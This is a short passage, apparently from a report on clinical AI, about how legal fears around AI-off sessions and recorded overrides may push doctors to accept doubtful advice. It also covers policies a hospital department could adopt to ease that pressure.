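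These fears could affect a department's efforts to preserve skill. An endoscopist who misses a cancer during an AI-off session might have to explain why the software was off. Doctors who know the hospital records every override might accept doubtful advice to avoid defending a disagreement later. Two of the radiologists in Kim's aneurysm study already felt this kind of pressure.

A department could reduce the pressure by adopting a written policy on AI-off sessions, explaining it to patients, and getting legal advice on how it stores and uses override records. It could also do most of its testing on recorded cases, where a mistake cannot harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit.
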